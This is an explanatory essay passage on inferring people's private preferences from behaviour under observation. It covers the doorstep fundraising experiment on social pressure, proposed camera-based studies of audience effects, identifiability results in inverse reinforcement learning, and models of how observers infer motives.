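For the hospital, the plain flyer reduced door opening by 4.0 points. Only 34% of people noticed the flyer, so door opening among them must have fallen by about 11.6 points. At 4 points per dollar, the visit was worth roughly −$2.90 to them on average.

The estimated cost of refusing is higher in the full model, at $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the research centre. This is partly because some people stayed in because they wanted to give, which hides some of the avoidance. By the model's estimates, the hospital's flyer drew 0.7% of households to the door and drove 4.5% away.

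These estimates imply that social pressure mostly works on people who already care a little about the charity. Each dollar given to the hospital relieves 37.5 cents' worth of discomfort, which isn't enough to make someone with no interest in the charity give. But if the first dollar also brings 70 cents' worth of satisfaction, the two benefits add up to more than a dollar, so the person gives a little. They would still rather have missed the visit, because a small gift leaves most of the discomfort in place.

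The model predicts that without social pressure, 74.5% of the hospital's donors and 84.8% of the research centre's would still have given. A learner that treated every gift as a free choice would therefore misread about a quarter of the hospital's donors. It would misread more of them if it also assumed they were glad to be asked, because only about half of the donors to each charity were better off for the visit.

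### What the estimate depends on

That people avoid collectors is clear from the doors that stayed shut, but the dollar figures need stronger assumptions. DellaVigna and colleagues list seven:

- A dollar matters equally to everybody, however much they give.
- Altruism follows a bell curve, with everyone who would fall below zero counted as having none.
- The satisfaction of giving grows with the logarithm of the gift.
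- Everybody feels the same pressure from a given charity.
- The pressure ends at $10.
- Raising the chance of being in costs as much as lowering it by the same amount.
- Giving by post isn't worth the trouble.

They relaxed several of these assumptions. Letting the cost of staying in differ from the cost of going out hardly changed the results. Changing the shape of the altruism curve mattered more, and the estimated cost of refusing the hospital became $2.42 in one version and $5.00 in another. When fitted to the data, a model without social pressure had errors more than four times as large.

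The model also assumes that avoiding a collector doesn't harm a person's reputation. That is doubtful for people who ticked the box, since the collector and possibly the neighbours could see the tick. But if people worried about this, some who wanted to avoid the visit would have left the box blank, so the experiment would have understated how many people wanted to avoid it.

Another possibility is that a flyer made the charities look worse. If so, large gifts should have fallen too, and they didn't.

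A harder objection is that people may like the charity but dislike spending time with a stranger at the door. The researchers reply that such people would have given by post or online, and almost nobody did. This is convincing for someone who would have given $50, but less so for the small gifts that disappeared, because few people would look for a stamp to send $5. So the $3.75 may include some irritation at the interruption as well as the discomfort of refusing.

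It also applies to a particular kind of request. In a 2012 summary for Oxford University Press, the researchers expected similar results for other high-pressure appeals, such as phone campaigns and charity auctions, but less similar ones for letters. Most of these households probably gave to other charities too, perhaps for quite different reasons.

### The same experiment with a camera

Several comparisons could do for video what the flyers did for charity:

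| Comparison | What it could measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The same people with and without knowing about the camera | The effect of knowing | Secret filming invades their privacy |
| The same people filming for different audiences | How the effect depends on who will watch | Even the smallest audience may have some effect |
| Clips people posted and clips they kept | What they choose to show | They knew about the camera in both |
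| Evenings when people leave an optional camera on or turn it off | Whom the camera puts under pressure, and how much | People also turn cameras off for privacy |

The first comparison is the most direct but the hardest to justify, because nobody should film people in their kitchens without permission. Volunteers could agree to a month in which a camera records on evenings they can't predict, and they could delete whatever they like before a researcher sees it. But they would know that the camera might be recording on any evening, so the study would probably underestimate the effect. Flatmates, children and visitors would also need protection, and people who accept such a study may be unusually relaxed about being watched.

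Varying the audience is easier to do openly. Before each recording, researchers could tell participants whether the clip will go to counting software, one researcher or a public channel. They would have to pay participants the same amount each time and choose the audience at random, so that the evenings were otherwise alike.

A learner could use unposted footage to measure how selectively people post. Suppose somebody films 100 evenings and scrubs the pan on 60 of them. They post 30 of the scrubbing clips and 5 of the rinsing clips, so scrubbing makes up 86% of what viewers see. Posting has multiplied the odds of scrubbing by 4, which adds 1.4 on the log-odds scale, and a learner with both the posted and unposted clips can subtract that amount. It still can't determine how often the person would have scrubbed on those 100 evenings without a camera. Collecting unposted footage also raises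 a privacy concern, because people chose not to show it to anyone. Software on their own phones could count the actions and send researchers only the totals, which would expose much less.

The last comparison is closest to the flyer with the box. Participants would have a kitchen camera with an off switch they could use without losing pay. Each morning they would learn whether that evening's footage would go to the counting software or to a public page. Someone who scrubs only for viewers would have a reason to turn the camera off more often on public evenings, because that saves them the scrubbing, while someone who scrubs because they like a clean pan would have little reason to.

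A second trial could supply a price, as the survey did for the doorstep. Suppose offering a dollar an evening raises the use of the camera by 4 percentage points, and a public audience lowers it by 12 points. Being watched by the public would then cost the average participant about $3 an evening. (These figures are invented.)

People might also turn the camera off because they are in their underwear or having an argument. The equivalent of gifts by post would be clean pans that nobody filmed. A bottle of washing-up liquid that counts presses could show whether people still washed up properly with the camera off. If they did, they were avoiding the camera rather than the chore. The bottle also monitors people, but the hospital staff in Jena reacted much more to a student in the room than to dispensers that couldn't identify them.

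Like the doorstep experiment, this design lets researchers learn about private motives from the occasions people choose to avoid, so they don't need to see what people do in private. Everyone can know about the camera, and they can turn it off without penalty.

### What several environments can identify

Mathematical work on IRL shows which questions such comparisons could answer. The fundraising study belongs to structural econometrics, the branch of economics that estimates preferences from choices. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this field and IRL developed separately but arrived at similar mathematics and share the problem of partial identifiability.

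In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh show how observing somebody in other environments can reduce it.

In one example, a person in a maze always walks to square x. Only x may be rewarding, or square y on the way may be rewarding too. Moving the walls changes the distances and so shows which explanation is right. If the person goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, then y is rewarding in itself, and the distances indicate how rewarding it is.

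Amin and Singh show that when the experimenter can build any environment, the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The experimenter offers the person choices between a state and a gamble on the best and worst states, and narrows down the odds at which the person switches. Real experimenters can move a wall or a camera but not much else.

The environments also have to differ in ways that help identify the reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two grid layouts, where lessons from one leave the reward ambiguous but lessons from the other yield a reward that works in both. Footage from a hundred similar cleaning channels may therefore reveal less about private tastes than footage from a few evenings with a different audience.

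Cao and colleagues show how much of a reward function cannot be learned from behaviour in a single environment. With n situations and k possible actions in each, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The probabilities of the actions in each situation must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers unknown, one for each situation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the same limit for econometrics and machine learning.

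In the greasy pan example, there are two situations (filmed and alone) and two actions (scrubbing and rinsing), so the reward function has four numbers. Behaviour gives two of them, the log odds of +1 on camera and −1 alone. A third is trivial, because adding the same constant to all four rewards never changes a choice. The fourth is how much the person likes or dislikes being filmed at all. Behaviour doesn't reveal it, because adding 5 to the value of both actions on camera, or subtracting 5, wouldn't change what the person does.

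The proof by Cao and colleagues that two sufficiently different environments are enough relies on the person's actions having different consequences in each. In a single environment, the immediate value of an action is mixed with the value of what it leads to, and changing the consequences separates them. In practice, the two environments should differ a lot, because when they are nearly alike, small errors in measuring behaviour can become large errors in the inferred reward.

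But when people have no control over the camera, we can't use this result to identify whether they like being filmed. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the reward is never fully identifiable when part of the situation changes on its own, regardless of what the person does. Their example is the wind in a grid that a person is trying to cross. Observing more people under different winds rules out some possible rewards, but never all but one. They don't discuss audiences, but a camera that somebody else turns on and off fits their definition.

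This also explains why the flyers were so useful. People can't influence whether a collector calls without warning. The flyer let them influence whether the visit took place, and their choice revealed how much they disliked it. Similarly, if people could switch off a camera, their choice would reveal how much they disliked being filmed.

A household robot may need to know only what its owner would want with nobody watching, not whether the owner likes being filmed. Rolland and colleagues show that the best behaviour under new conditions can be computed even when the reward isn't identifiable. In their grid of 400 states, observing experts under four wind patterns was enough to compute the best behaviour under any other pattern.

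The difficulty for video is that footage people know about never shows them unwatched. Cao and colleagues note that nobody can identify the rewards of a state that a person never reaches, because there are no actions to observe there. A learner therefore has to extrapolate to how people would act with no audience.

The learner can still draw a useful conclusion from the weaker assumption that an audience can only make scrubbing more likely. Suppose the person scrubs 73% of the time for a public channel, 62% for relatives and 38% for counting software, which gives log odds of about +1, +0.5 and −0.5. Even without knowing the exact effect of any audience, the learner can infer that the person's private taste for scrubbing is −0.5 or lower, so the person usually rinses when alone. This conclusion could be wrong if some audience discouraged scrubbing, for example because the person didn't want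 to seem fussy in front of friends.

### How people discount public virtue

People make a rough correction of this kind when they judge each other. In *Virtue Discounting*, Kraft-Todd, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2023) found that participants judged generous and impartial behavior as less virtuous when it was public than when it was private. The discount was larger for generosity than for impartiality. Much of the discount came from participants' inference that people who acted in public were acting less on principle.

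This correction goes in the right direction, but it may be too large or too small. An observer who dismissed every gift on the doorstep as a response to pressure would be wrong about three quarters of the hospital's donors. Observers also might not expect that the correction should be larger for the more popular charity. Refusing the children's hospital was more uncomfortable than refusing the obscure research centre, so pressure accounted for a larger share of the hospital's donors, and a gift to the hospital was weaker evidence that the donor would have given without pressure.

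Nobody seems to have tested whether observers' discounts match measured effects like these. Researchers could use the doorstep experiment to do so by describing the two charities to observers, asking what share of donors would have given without pressure, and comparing the answers with the model's 74.5% and 84.8%.

### Models with room for an audience

The game-show model of reputation already includes viewers. Two newer models of how people infer motives don't, but either could take an audience term.

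*Inferring Hidden Motives* presents the Utility Bayesian Model, which describes how somebody learns what another person values from a series of choices. One player chooses between two ways of dividing points between themselves and a passive second player. The value of an option is

$$U = V_{\text{self}}\,x^{\gamma} + V_{\text{other}}\,y^{\gamma} - \alpha\max(y-x,0)^{\gamma} - \beta\max(x-y,0)^{\gamma}$$

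where x is the chooser's payoff and y is the other player's. The V weights measure self-interest and altruism, α is the dislike of being behind, β is the dislike of being ahead, and γ allows large amounts to count for more or less than in proportion. The observer starts with a range of beliefs about the weights and updates them after each choice, using the softmax rule and Bayes' rule.

The model predicted participants' guesses about each other more accurately than over 15,000 alternatives that sort people into fixed types. It also showed that participants making choices disliked being ahead more than being behind, while those predicting the choices initially expected the opposite. A correction that relies on people's intuitions about motives could repeat such errors.

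The researchers deliberately left out reputation and chose a simple game so that it wouldn't matter. They also warn that when a model omits a motive, that motive's effect shows up in the estimates of other motives.

A small example shows what this would do in front of viewers. Suppose a player gives their own points a weight of 0.9 and a stranger's 0.1, close to the nine-to-one ratio that the study found. The player can take 5 points and leave 1, or take 3 and leave 3. If we ignore inequality and set γ and the temperature to 1, taking 5 is worth 4.6 and the equal split is worth 3, so the player chooses the equal split 17% of the time.

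Now suppose viewers make the equal split worth an extra 1.5, so the player chooses it 48% of the time. A learner given the weight of 0.9 but no term for the viewers will estimate the weight on the stranger's points at 0.85, which would mean the player cares about the stranger almost as much as about themselves. As with the filmed pan, adding a term for the viewers wouldn't fix this unless there were some way to tell how large it should be.

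*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* comes closer to including an audience, because its costs depend on who else is there. The cost of an action is the physical effort plus the discomfort:

$$\text{discomfort} = \text{risk} \times (1 - \text{intimacy})^{\gamma}$$

Risk here means how much an action exposes people to each other. Suppose biting from the same burrito has a risk of 4, and γ is 1. The discomfort is then 0.4 for close friends with an intimacy of 0.9, and 3.2 for colleagues with an intimacy of 0.2. If the colleagues share the burrito anyway, an observer should conclude that they wanted it badly or had no knife to cut it with.

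The viewer of a video could take the companion's place in this formula, with a stranger causing more discomfort than a sister. But viewers also reward people for some actions, so the model would need to include reward as well as discomfort. It would also have to account for more than intimacy, since a boss and a fan may be equally distant but want to see different things.

The method uses a language model to list what else the people in a story could have done, which could be especially useful for video. The language model also scores each option for desire, effort and risk, and the probabilistic model then infers which motives best explain the people's choice. A learner that watched a cleaning video would need a similar list, including the option of leaving the pan until morning. So far, the researchers have tested the method on written stories, in six experiments with 1,554 participants,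 but not on video.

No video-trained model appears to correct for the audience in this way. The progress rewards described earlier learn from frames and sometimes an instruction, but not from information about the intended audience. As a first step, builders could record whether each clip was public, meant for relatives, made for research or sold by the minute, and let the model estimate a separate effect for each. They would still need some unwatched behaviour, or behaviour that people could choose to hide, to establish a baseline without audience effects.

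Some preferences may be easier to learn without video. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published use of IRL in the real world, in which Google Maps learned from 110 million trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery. This improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. People usually have little reason to choose a route home to impress anyone, but there is no comparable record of how they wash their pans.
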